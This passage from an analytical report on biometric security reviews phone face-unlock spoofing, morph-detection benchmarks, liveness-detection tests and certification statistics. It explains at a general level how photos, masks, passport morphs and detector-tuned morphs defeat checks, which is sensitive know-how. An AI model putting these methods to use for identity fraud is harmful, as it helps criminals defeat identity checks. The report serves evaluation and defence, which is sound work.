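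Each phone in these surveys counts as either fooled or not fooled, so a phone that opened once in twenty tries could count the same as one that opened every time. Which? wrote in 2023 that the photos worked "easily and repeatedly", but neither organisation's published totals include the number of tries per phone or the share that failed.

### What the makers replied

Few makers disputed the results. The exception was HMD Global, which sells Nokia phones. The company told Which? that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem. It's hard to say who was right without knowing how many attempts each side made.

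Most of the other companies said that face unlock is a convenience and that users have safer options. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern. Honor accepts that photos, videos or silicone masks can trick two-dimensional systems. OnePlus makes every user read a notice that, in rare cases, an object or a similar-looking person might fool the camera. Which? considers that warning inadequate, and it lists six OnePlus models among the phones that a photo can unlock and that don't warn users properly. Google told Which? that phone makers choose how strong a system to build.

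The convenience argument is reasonable for banking. Axworthy, in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, found that many British banks accept face login only on iPhones, and that others require one of Android's stronger biometric classes. The argument is weaker for the rest of the phone. Speight points out that a thief who gets past the lock screen can read private messages and send emails from the owner's account, which is commonly used to reset other passwords.

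### Android's limits on spoofs

Google, which develops Android, publishes limits on how often a fake may succeed. Google (2018) introduced a spoof acceptance rate because the usual two error rates don't take an active attacker into account. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* divides phones into three classes by this rate:

| Class | Fakes accepted, all types together | Limit for any one type | What it may unlock |
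|---|---|---|---|
| 3, formerly "strong" | up to 7% | 40% (7% recommended) | screen and apps |
| 2, formerly "weak" | up to 20% | 40% (20% recommended) | screen and apps, with restrictions |
| 1, formerly "convenience" | up to 30% | 40% (30% recommended) | screen only |

Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* said that a class called strong should allow closer to 1% than 7%. The limit for a single type of artefact seems the larger weakness, because a phone can be in Class 3 even if one type opens it four times in ten, provided that the others rarely work. ISO/IEC's figure for the worst type is meant to reveal this.

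The minimum test is also small, with ten people and ten tries each. Seven successes in 100 tries are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so a phone near the 7% limit could pass or fail by chance.

Which? suspected that the phones it fooled belonged in Class 1. Some may not have qualified even for that, because a phone falls outside all three classes if a print fools it more than 40% of the time. Which? also compared its findings with a voluntary European standard under which two-dimensional face recognition should be fooled no more than once in 50,000 times. Android sets the same limit on how often a phone may accept a randomly chosen wrong face. The European limit probably also refers to randomly chosen faces, in which case a test with photos of the owner can't show that a phone exceeds it.

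### Masks and depth

A mask has depth, unlike a print. In 2018 the Forbes reporter Thomas Brewster commissioned a 3D-printed copy of his head and tried it on five phones. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), it unlocked four Android models but not the iPhone X, which has Apple's depth sensor. Either the copy wasn't accurate enough or the phone checks more than shape, but one failure with one head on one depth-sensing phone isn't enough to tell which.

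In *UiAs*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using three popular phones or tablets from each of four manufacturers. They registered a person's face on each device, then made 30 attempts per device with somebody else wearing a custom mask of that person. The masks worked in 64% of the 360 attempts, with success rates from 37% for one manufacturer to 83% for another. Flat copies of the face failed on all four manufacturers' devices, although consumer organisations unlock most phones with a photo. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues picked better devices or used worse pictures.

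Chen and colleagues counted failed attempts, so their results can be used to estimate an attacker's chance of getting in. Android requires phones in Classes 1 and 2 to ask for a PIN or password after three failed tries. Even at the lowest of the four success rates, a mask wearer would have about a 75% chance of getting in within three tries, if the tries are independent. Chen and colleagues were arguing for a new detector that uses radio waves and sound, so they had a reason to show that existing phones fail. They also withheld the makers' names, so owners can't look up their own phones. Each mask cost about $2,000, which is too much for most petty thieves but not for someone targeting a particular person's bank account.

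### Copies and optimised patterns

A printed photo and a pair of optimised glasses defeat different parts of the system. When a print unlocks a phone, the liveness check has failed but the matcher has not, because the picture does show the owner. Someone wearing the glasses is a living person who blinks and moves normally, but the matcher gets their identity wrong. Better liveness detection would stop the print but not necessarily the glasses.

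Optimised patterns are the more important scientific result, because they show that someone who looks nothing like the victim can get a high match score, but they are much less of a practical threat than copies of the victim's face. Sharif and colleagues needed a copy of the system, and later studies with patches and reflections used open matchers instead of products. Android's spoof tests focus on copies of the owner's face and exclude optimised patterns, though its guidance says it is plausible that researchers will one day show such patterns working against depth-based systems.

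Some work already combines the two approaches. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed face coverings with optimised shapes that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. This is a count of systems, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the 64% for ordinary masks. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that such a covering needs specialised 3D printing and a precise fit to the wearer's face. A thief has little reason to go to that trouble while a photo from an office printer unlocks so many Android phones, but would have more reason if other manufacturers fixed that weakness, as Samsung did with the S26.

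## Benchmarks of morph detectors on hidden data

Liveness detection cannot detect a morph, because the traveller at the gate is a living person and the fraud is in the passport photo. Face matchers also accept many morphs, so an agency that lets applicants supply their own photos needs other software to detect them. Research groups often publish error rates for morph detectors, but they usually choose the test photos themselves. Since June 2018, NIST has run an open test in which developers submit their detectors and never see the photos.

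### What the detectors look for

A single-image detector looks for traces of the morphing process in the suspect photo, such as inconsistent skin texture, smudges around the irises and nostrils, or odd patterns in the image noise. Developers usually train it on morphs and genuine photos. The traces depend on the software that made the morph, so a detector trained to find the double images left by landmark blending, for instance, may miss a diffusion morph.

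Differential detectors, which also have a trusted photo, usually build on face recognition. Ngan and Grother explain that these detectors compare identities instead of looking for image flaws. In the earlier angle example, a morph was 45 degrees from each of the two people in it, further than most genuine photos but much closer than a stranger's. A differential detector in effect looks for that intermediate distance. An old passport photo, an injury or plastic surgery can also put an honest traveller at that distance.

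Demorphing is a differential method that tries to undo the blend. If a morph M gives weight α to a criminal C and the rest to an accomplice A, software that has M and a live photo of C can reverse the weighted average pixel by pixel and solve for the accomplice:

A = (M − αC) / (1 − α)

If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the accomplice's photo and 200 in the criminal's, an equal blend gives 150, and the formula gives (150 − 0.5 × 200) / 0.5 = 100, the accomplice's value. If the passport photo is genuine, M and C show the same person, and so does the formula's output. In both cases, a matcher compares the output with the live face, and a low score suggests a morph.

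In practice α is unknown, and the live photo differs from the one in the morph. The original method normally uses a weight of 0.3, which would turn the 150 into about 129, less than halfway back to 100. Newer versions use neural networks to generate the missing face.

### Where each kind can run

| Stage | Photo the agency can trust | Detectors that can run |
|---|---|---|
| First application by post or online | none | single-image |
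| Renewal | earlier photos of the applicant, if those are genuine | single-image and differential |
| Application in person | photo taken at the counter | single-image and differential |
| Border gate | live image from the gate | single-image and differential |

The best time to stop a morph is at the first passport application, because the passport hasn't been issued yet. But an office that receives only a photo has to rely on the weaker kind of detector.

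Differential detection is also harder at the counter than at the gate, because the person at the counter is the accomplice. Attackers often paste the blended centre of the face into the accomplice's photo, so the hair, ears and outline are entirely the accomplice's. *Face Re-morphing*, a paper on a new differential detector, explains that the morph can then be closer to the live person, which leaves less of a difference to find. An office that has just photographed the applicant could put that photo in the passport instead of the submitted one.

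When someone applies for a renewal, the agency can also search its whole database for faces that resemble the new photo. A genuine photo should match the applicant's earlier photos with very high scores, while a morph should match them with lower scores and perhaps also match photos of the second person. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues found that this check might work for renewals but was not effective for new applicants, who have no earlier photos on file.

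### How NIST runs its test

Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, describe the morphs in three tiers:

| Tier | How the morphs were made | Number in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low quality | free online tool, with visible flaws | 1,183 |
| 2, automated | methods from academic research | 171 to 12,752 in each main set |
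| 3, high quality | mostly by hand with commercial tools | sets of 323 and 108, plus 61 printed and scanned |

NIST measures false alarms on about a million police mugshots and 870,000 visa photos. It compares detectors at the same false alarm rate because developers' own thresholds vary too much. On the tier 1 morphs, for example, one Norwegian detector missed every morph and raised almost no false alarms, while one from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, missed 4% of the morphs but flagged 71% of the mugshots. At the same threshold, the Darmstadt detector flagged almost none of the visa photos, so an agency can't assume that a false alarm rate measured on one kind of photo will hold for its own photos.

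### The results in 2020

In July 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of one set. NIST had made that set from hidden photos, but with a morphing method that the Bologna group had published. The same detector missed 90% to 100% of the other sets of digital morphs, so it had evidently learned to recognise morphs made with that one method.

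At a 1% false alarm rate, differential detectors did no better, but one from Darmstadt missed at most 16% of morphs when NIST allowed false alarms on 10% of genuine photos. Its false alarm rate also depended heavily on the choice of genuine photos. At the developers' threshold, it missed 3% of the morphs in one of the automated sets and flagged 2% of the genuine portraits used to make them. At the same threshold, it flagged 38% of the mugshots and 30% of the visa photos, which NIST had paired with webcam pictures. A laboratory with only the first set might have thought the detector was nearly ready for use.

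### Printing and scanning

Many passport offices accept paper photos and scan them. Printing and scanning blurs or removes the small traces that single-image detectors rely on and adds new ones. NIST tested this in 2020 by printing morphs and genuine photos on a photo printer and scanning them at 300 dots per inch.

Seven of the nine single-image detectors flagged more than half of the genuine scanned photos at their developers' thresholds, and two flagged all of them. The Bologna detector instead missed 49% of its own group's kind of morph after printing and scanning, though it had missed none in digital form. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 64% to 5%, so scanning seems to have shifted its scores for all photos toward genuine. With only 61 scanned morphs, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 36% to 62%, but the increase from zero is far too large to be chance.

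An agency that receives both digital and printed photos probably needs a separate detection threshold for each. If applicants can choose which to submit, an attacker can send whichever form the detector handles worse.

### Progress since 2020

Ngan and colleagues showed how the best detectors had done over three years on the 323 handmade morphs, at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Date | Morphs missed, best single-image detector | Morphs missed, best differential detector |
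|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 100% | 100% |
| September 2021 | 98.5% | 100% |
| November 2022 | 95.4% | 35.7% |

The improvement in 2022 came from secunet, a German company that also sells border gates. Across all of NIST's morph sets, its detector missed between 9% and 36% of the morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. But at 0.1% it missed every morph, which means it gave at least one in a thousand genuine pairs of photos a score as suspicious as that of the most obvious morph.

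The company has since improved the detector. On its website, secunet advertises a 94% detection rate at about four false alarms per hundred genuine photos. At about one false alarm per hundred, the detection rate is 82%. Both detection rates are for handmade morphs only.

In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they had been trained on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall to well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs and were more consistent across morphing methods, including ones that NIST keeps secret.

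Little had changed by May 2026. According to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan of NIST said that a leading differential detector would catch roughly 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and that new kinds of morph remained a problem for single-image detection. She thought the best systems were very close to being useful and suggested running them behind the scenes, with staff investigating flagged cases afterwards.

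The summary table on NIST's results page, updated in January 2026, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. A detector misses at least as many morphs at this rate as at 1%, and the 2022 results show that it might miss far more.

### The Bologna platform

The University of Bologna's biometrics laboratory, BioLab, runs a second public test on hidden photos. Its *Single-image Morph Attack Detection* and *Differential Morph Attack Detection* set out the rules and the sets of photos. The largest single-image set has 25,200 morphs from 16 morphing algorithms. A "hard" subset contains the 6,522 morphs that three commercial matchers matched to all ten live photos of each of the two people blended in them. Testing on the hard subset is a good idea because a detector gains little by catching morphs that would fail at the gate anyway.

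BioLab fixes the miss rate at 10%, 5% or 1% and reports the false alarm rate at each. NIST does the reverse, so readers can't compare the two sets of figures directly. BioLab's largest single-image set also has only 300 genuine photos, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.33%. The platform therefore can't precisely measure performance at NIST's false alarm rate of 0.003 (0.3%). NIST's million mugshots would produce about 3,000 false alarms at that rate.

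The Bologna platform covers printing and scanning better, with 3,703 printed and scanned morphs in one single-image set compared with NIST's 61 in 2020. It also makes developers wait 15 or 30 days between submissions to the same benchmark, which limits how far they can tune a detector through repeated testing.

### Detectors for unfamiliar morphs

Researchers have tried several ways to make detectors less dependent on particular morphing software. SelfMAD, a single-image detector from the University of Ljubljana, is trained without any morphs. Its developers add traces like those left by morphing to ordinary photos and train the detector to find them. Marija Ivanovska, who works on SelfMAD, said in May 2026 that this made it better at detecting unfamiliar and high-quality morphs, according to Biometric Update. The approach still depends on the developers guessing which traces future morphs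 will have.

Ismayilov and Spreeuwers (2026), in *SFDemorpher*, use demorphing, which does not rely on traces. They trained a neural network on both morphs and genuine documents, with computer-generated people making up 80% of the training data. They tested it on 13 morphing methods, only one of which they had used in training. Many of the other 12 blend landmarks, as a second training method did, so they were not entirely new to the network.

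They report equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of morphs as it falsely flags genuine photos. On one collection of 200 people, the rates were:

| Detector | At the gate | At the passport office |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, an ordinary matcher | 0.20% | 11.88% |
| ACIdA, an earlier differential detector | 2.25% | 10.50% |
| SFDemorpher | 0.25% | 5.33% |

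At the gate, demorphing added nothing to what an ordinary matcher could do with a suitable threshold. A threshold chosen to separate morphs from genuine photos can be much stricter than the ones in use, which are set to reject strangers. The genuine photos in this collection were probably easier to match than a ten-year-old passport photo would be, and there were only 400 genuine pairs, so 0.25% is a single pair. These figures don't show that the problem at gates is solved, especially since NIST's leading detectors still miss far more morphs on harder photos.

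At the passport office, the error rate fell by more than half, and it rose only to 6.73% when the researchers simulated printing and scanning. But catching 99% of the morphs there would have meant flagging 21% of genuine applicants.

Newer detectors can also fail on morphs made with older methods. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) describes a detector that asks a general-purpose AI model questions about pairs of photos. With the best wording, it caught all 80 morphs from two newer methods but missed 23 of the 40 made by landmark blending, the oldest and least resource-intensive method. The overall miss rate of 19% does not show this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it would use landmark blending.

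### What hidden data can and can't control for

Hiding the photos stops developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident, and from reporting results only for the photos on which their product does well. It also lets NIST use far more genuine photos than most laboratories have, which is how it found that a detector with good results on portraits could falsely flag 38% of genuine mugshots as morphs.

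Even when the test photos are hidden, a detector may already be familiar with the kind of morphs in them, as the Bologna detector's 5% miss rate in 2020 shows. NIST therefore also keeps some of its morphing methods secret and adds new ones as they emerge, most recently two based on diffusion models. But the test can only include methods that NIST knows about, so a detector's score may fall when a new one appears.

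The larger gap is that nobody made the test morphs to fool a particular detector. A criminal who obtained a copy of the detector could make several morphs, run them through it and submit the one it scored as most genuine. If the detector catches 72% of morphs and its verdicts on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. With ten versions it is about 96%. Verdicts on versions made from the same two faces would not be independent, which would lower these figures. But an attacker could also retouch one morph repeatedly while watching the score, which might work better than making new ones at random.

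To measure how well a detector catches morphs that were tested against it, a benchmark could give a team of morph makers access to the detector before scoring it. The published rules of the NIST and Bologna tests don't include this step, so their miss rates apply to attackers who can't check their morphs in advance.

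## Tests of liveness detection with real attacks

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides tests of liveness detectors by where the images come from. A technology test runs software on stored images, which is cheap and repeatable. A scenario test has volunteers use the system under simulated conditions, and an operational test takes place where the system is in use. The last two cost more and are harder to repeat, but they include things stored images leave out, such as users who hold the phone badly.

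### Passive and active detection

Passive detectors, which look for signs of a fake in an ordinary image, can run on a server and work with almost any camera. NIST gives two examples of where they could be used: on a passport photo taken in a shop, and at a border post whose cameras have no liveness hardware.

Active detectors, which provoke a reaction such as a blink, get information that a single photo doesn't contain. But they take longer, users can fail them by misunderstanding the instructions, and an attacker in a flexible mask can also turn their head.

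Testers can run a hundred passive detectors on the same stored attack, but they have to present each attack live to an active detector, because the right response depends on the prompt the system has just given.

### NIST's test on stored images

In early 2023, NIST invited developers to submit passive detectors free of charge. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 detectors from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine photos. The attacks were of nine publicly known types, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST didn't announce which types it would use. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers could detect well.

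For each detector, NIST found the threshold at which it flagged 1% of genuine photos, and then counted the attacks it missed. These are the results for impersonation:

| Attack type | Attack images | Missed by the best detector | Missed by the tenth best | Missed by four detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
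| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Undisclosed, "type 7" | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed, "type 1" | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed, "type 4" | 619 | 13% | 59% | 10% |

Even the tenth-best figures give too favorable a picture of the field. Half of the 82 detectors missed at least 90% of type 1 attacks, and 13 missed all of them.

The best detector differed from one row to the next. One from the American company ID R&D missed no ordinary prints or screens, but it missed 42% of the attacks in each of types 4 and 7. A buyer who saw only the figure for prints would have thought it nearly perfect. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use one of those two types, as in the ISO/IEC example of the system with one blind spot.

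The two rows for prints use the same kind of attack, but in the second the picture fills the frame, hiding the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Every detector had a higher error rate on these zoomed pictures. One from Alice Biometrics missed no ordinary prints but fell out of the top ten on the zoomed ones, where the tenth-best detector missed 6%. Some detectors probably learned to look for the edge of a tablet, which is a poor clue because an attacker can hide it by holding the picture closer.

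Scores also depended on the operating point. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, one of iProov's detectors missed every type 1 attack and tied for last. The same detector ranked first of all 82 when NIST instead fixed the miss rate at 1% and counted false alarms. It had failed to process 1.6% of genuine photos, which NIST counts as false alarms, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%. For type 1 attacks, it would have been the best product in the test for an operator who could tolerate false alarms on 7% of genuine users, but useless to one who could tolerate only 1%.

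Results also depended on what the detector was meant to catch. Developers could submit a separate function for catching evasion. A detector from Cyberlink missed 1% of the silicone masks when looking for impersonation and 60% of the same masks when looking for evasion.

### Combining detectors

Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores of four strong detectors, from Cyberlink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON, and applied one threshold to the total. Suppose scores run from −1 for genuine to +1 for an attack, and a mask gets −0.6 from one detector and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 from the others. The first detector alone would pass it, but the total of 0.9 suggests an attack. Combining the scores cut the miss rate on type 1 attacks from 7% for the best single detector to 0.4%. The combination was at least as good as the best single detector on every impersonation type.

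This is probably the most useful result of the test, because it suggests that different products make different mistakes. But the gain is somewhat overstated, since NIST chose the four detectors after seeing how they did on the same images. The four also took about 11 seconds of computing per photo in total, although an operator could run them in parallel. Combining detectors can also do worse than using the best one alone if some of them are weak. Four detectors looking for evasion together missed 15% of zoomed prints, while the best single one missed 6%.

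The scores are out of date, since developers submitted the software in January and February 2023 and have had almost four years to replace it. The large differences between attack types are more likely to have lasted than any company's rank. NIST also did not test active detectors, special hardware such as depth sensors, or injection attacks.

Even the best rows overstate the performance a buyer would get. NIST picked each threshold after seeing the scores, so every detector operated at exactly 1% false alarms, whereas a customer has to use a threshold chosen beforehand on other people's photos.

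### The first Homeland Security test

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested liveness detection in a setting closer to remote identity checks. Vendors set their own thresholds, aiming for 1% false alarms. DHS then set a limit of 3% each for false alarms and missed attacks, and applied both limits to each system's worst results across phones and attack types.

According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the Department of Homeland Security's RIVTD test involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. The department chose six active and 15 passive systems to represent the state of the art. Volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems processed images that staff had already collected. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes classes of attack from A, the simplest,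 to C.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of screens and printouts, the cheapest attacks, although the median system missed only 2%. When each active system is counted separately on iPhone and Android, ten of the 12 combinations were within the limit for class A attacks, but only six were for the harder classes B and C.

Active systems generally rejected more genuine users than passive systems did. The best active system accepted 94% of genuine users, the median 85% and the worst 41%, so none met the 3% limit on false rejections. The median passive system rejected no genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62%. The passive systems had an advantage because the selfies were taken in good light under staff supervision.

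Four systems stopped every attack, but none of them kept false alarms under 3% on every phone. Two were active, and all the active systems exceeded that limit. The other two were passive. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's system met the limit on two Android phones but not on an iPhone 14, and the other passive system exceeded it on all three.

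Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The gap was statistically significant in ten of the 12 combinations, while the department found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. One plausible reason for the age gap is that the test counts a check that produces no answer as a rejection, so it includes people who struggled with the instructions or ran out of time, even if the software never judged their faces to be fake. Either way, a bank using one of these systems would turn away older customers at about twice the rate of younger ones.

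### From one component to a complete check

A remote identity check has to validate the document and match the face as well as detect liveness, and a genuine user has to pass all three steps. The department calculated how 3,024 combinations of the tested products would perform. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met both the security and the usability targets.

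Three steps that each accept 77% of genuine users together accept about 46%, if their errors are independent. But most of the 3,024 combinations are probably ones no vendor would sell. SAIC also cites a study by the General Services Administration, another US agency, in which five complete commercial systems accepted a median of 85% of genuine users. This much higher rate suggests that vendors who assemble and tune a whole system avoid the worst pairings, though the median system still rejected about one genuine user in seven.

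SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory runs these tests, concludes that complying with requirements does not assure good performance without independent evaluation. SAIC has an interest in saying so because it sells testing, including to other clients, but the figures support the conclusion.

### Dim rooms and unsupervised selfies

Howard and colleagues, most of whom work at the SAIC laboratory, tested passive detectors without good light or helpful staff. In September 2024 they recruited 634 volunteers and photographed them with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They ran the photos through nine commercial detectors, eight of which customers were already using. All nine vendors had set their products to aim for 1% false alarms.

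| How the selfies were taken | Detectors under 3% false alarms on every phone | Average false alarm rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, guided by staff | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Office light, app takes the photo, no staff | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Near darkness, guided by staff | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

One detector flagged nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it flagged 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. The iPhone and Pixel figures are for the same software in the same enclosure, so a false alarm rate measured on one phone in one room is a poor predictor of the rate on another phone or in another room. The middle row is harder to interpret because the app also cropped the photos differently and the light was warmer and more frontal.

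The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether masks and prints also work better in the dark. Even if they don't, an operator whose customers complain about rejections in dim rooms may make the check less strict for everyone, which would make attacks easier in any light.

### The second Homeland Security test

The department repeated the exercise in 2025 with 645 volunteers and the same three phone models, and published the results in 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes class A as low-effort attacks such as printouts and screens, class B as masks and cut-out photos, and class C as attacks that need specialised hardware or more money.

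Eight of the 12 passive systems kept false alarms within the department's limit, now 5%, but only Paravision's kept missed attacks within the limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The next-best passive system missed roughly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as Paravision's. Three of the six active systems met the limit on missed attacks and two met the limit on false alarms, but only one, from Idemia, met both.

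| System | Type | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Idemia | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | active | 0% | 6% |

The two active systems in the table show the usual trade-off between stopping attacks and accepting genuine users. Identy.io's system stopped every attack but rejected slightly more genuine users than the limit allowed, while Idemia's let some attacks through and stayed just within that limit. Paravision's passive system did better than Idemia's on both measures and took 2.3 seconds instead of 23. This is good evidence that passive detection can match active detection, but it comes from only one product out of 12.

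The other passive systems may be better than they look. Each vendor chose its own threshold, and most seem to have favoured convenience, since eight of the 12 systems met the limit for users and only one met the limit for attacks. Paravision's entry in the first test missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 0.3% of genuine users. In *Paravision builds on RIVTD success with Liveness 2.0 release*, a sponsored post on Biometric Update, the company's product chief conceded that the recommended threshold may have favoured usability too much. NIST compares all detectors at the same false alarm rate, which is a better way to find the best one. The DHS results are closer to what a customer gets from a vendor's recommended settings.

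Harder attacks did not always succeed more often. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from Aware, another vendor, blocked every class C attack but failed to meet the overall attack limit, so its misses must have come from the cheaper classes. A buyer can't assume that a system that stops expensive masks also stops cut-out photos.

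The two tests are too different to show a trend. The limit on false alarms rose from 3% to 5%, and the limit on missed attacks must have risen too, since Idemia passed with 3.3%. Two passive systems stopped every attack in 2024 and none did in 2025, but the entrants had changed and the attacks may have been harder. Also, only companies that chose to identify themselves are publicly named.

### Certification

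Buyers see certificates more often than test reports. Certificates are usually based on the ISO/IEC standard on testing and reporting, which sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of attacks to the tester. *Biometric Standards Update* (Grother, 2025) describes a fixed set of required attacks as only a possible future standard. Certification schemes and laboratories therefore add their own rules.

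The vendor normally hires and pays the laboratory, whereas the NIST test was free and the department ran its own. Payment doesn't make a result false, but the vendor decides which version to submit, which level to aim for and whether to try again after failing.

Test levels limit how much effort the tester may spend. A product can be certified at the lowest level of the FIDO Alliance scale, which covers only attacks a layman can prepare in less than a day, and still fail completely against a good mask. iBeta, a commercial laboratory, offered only two levels for years. In 2025 it added a third, starting with faces, to cover what Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* calls sophisticated, targeted attacks. Before then, no product could have passed a test of that kind at iBeta, however good it was.

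The schemes also differ in whether they test the liveness check alone or the full system, as iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison* (2022) explains. In 2021, Stephanie Schuckers described FIDO's evaluation as the more holistic one, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) lists attack types for faces, so laboratories can't choose only easy ones. According to the document's revision history, the number of test subjects for attack tests rose from four to ten in 2017. In ISO/IEC's companion standard for mobile devices, the recommended minimum number of attack types also rose, from three to six.

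These certificates don't cover injection attacks, but vendors can have their products tested against a European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, which has its own levels. iProov (2025) announced that it had passed at level 4, "High", in tests by the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics. These levels are unrelated to iBeta's, so a buyer who compares a "level 4" with a "level 2" without asking what each one measures will be misled. According to its ballot text, the equivalent ISO/IEC standard will include guidance on writing a test plan, which is not the same as setting a pass mark.

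### What a clean record proves

Vendors like to report that no attack succeeded. How much this proves depends on the number of attacks. If the true success rate of an attack is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The approximation works well for more than about 30 attacks.

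| Test | Attacks | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST 2023, prints and screens | 1,417 | 0.2% |
| NIST 2023, silicone masks | 207 | 1.4% |
| DHS 2024, all attacks together | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| DHS 2024, one attack class on one phone, if evenly split | 133 | 2.3% |
| A laboratory test with 150 attacks | 150 | 2% |
| Android's minimum spoof test | 100 | 3% |

NIST reported the best result for silicone masks as "0 ± 0". It estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its own scores, which always gives zero misses when all 207 attacks were detected. The true miss rate could be anything up to about 1.4%.

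The row for one class on one phone assumes that each system faced all 1,200 attacks. This is plausible for the passive systems, which can share stored images. If the six active systems split the 1,200 live attacks between them, each faced about 200, or 67 per class, and the upper bound per class is about 4.5%. Stopping every attack in a class would then not be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a system was under the department's 3% limit. Showing that would take 100 attacks in the class without a miss.

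The laboratory test in the table comes from *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022). It followed the ISO/IEC standard and used 150 attacks, 50 genuine samples and six people. Even with no false alarms, 50 genuine samples would give an upper bound of 6% on the false alarm rate. If passing required stopping all 150 attacks, a product that misses 1% of attacks on average would still pass 22% of the time, and a vendor who could take the test three times with that product would have a 53% chance of passing at least once.

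The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they are not. A tester learns much less from presenting the same mask 25 times than from presenting 25 different masks. In the extreme case, each of the six people's faces either always works as an attack or never does. The 150 attempts then count as only six independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 2% to 39%.

Liveness limits are much looser than matching limits because a low miss rate takes so many attacks to demonstrate. NIST's rule for remote checks allows up to 7% of impostor attacks to succeed, and a laboratory can show that a product meets it if 43 attacks of the most successful type all fail. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000, the limit for false matches, would take 30,000 failed attacks of each type. Matching tests reach such numbers easily because software can compare every selfie with everybody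 else's document. The department's test of matchers produced more than 500,000 comparisons of different people from 1,633 volunteers. Liveness tests can't reuse data this way, because each new attack needs an artefact and someone to present it.

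## Experiments on human examiners

A person usually reviews whatever the software flags, and agencies without a morph detector rely on people from the start. Researchers have therefore tested how often people notice a morph, usually by showing them photos on a screen and counting their mistakes.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photo, but Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) argue in *Face morphing attacks* that this skill covers only familiar faces. Someone who has seen a friend in many lights, moods and haircuts knows how much that face varies. An officer checking a stranger's passport has one small photo, and can't easily tell whether a difference between the photo and the traveller comes from the camera, ten years of ageing or a different person.

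*Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) explains that when people look at a series of blends between two faces they know, they tend to see one person up to a certain point and the other after it. With strangers, this sharp boundary seems to appear only if people learn both faces beforehand. An officer has not learned them, so a halfway blend may pass for either person.

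Experience doesn't seem to make examiners more accurate. In an earlier experiment without morphs, 30 passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of photos of someone else and wrongly rejected 6% of correct ones. Their accuracy was unrelated to their experience, and they did no better than students.

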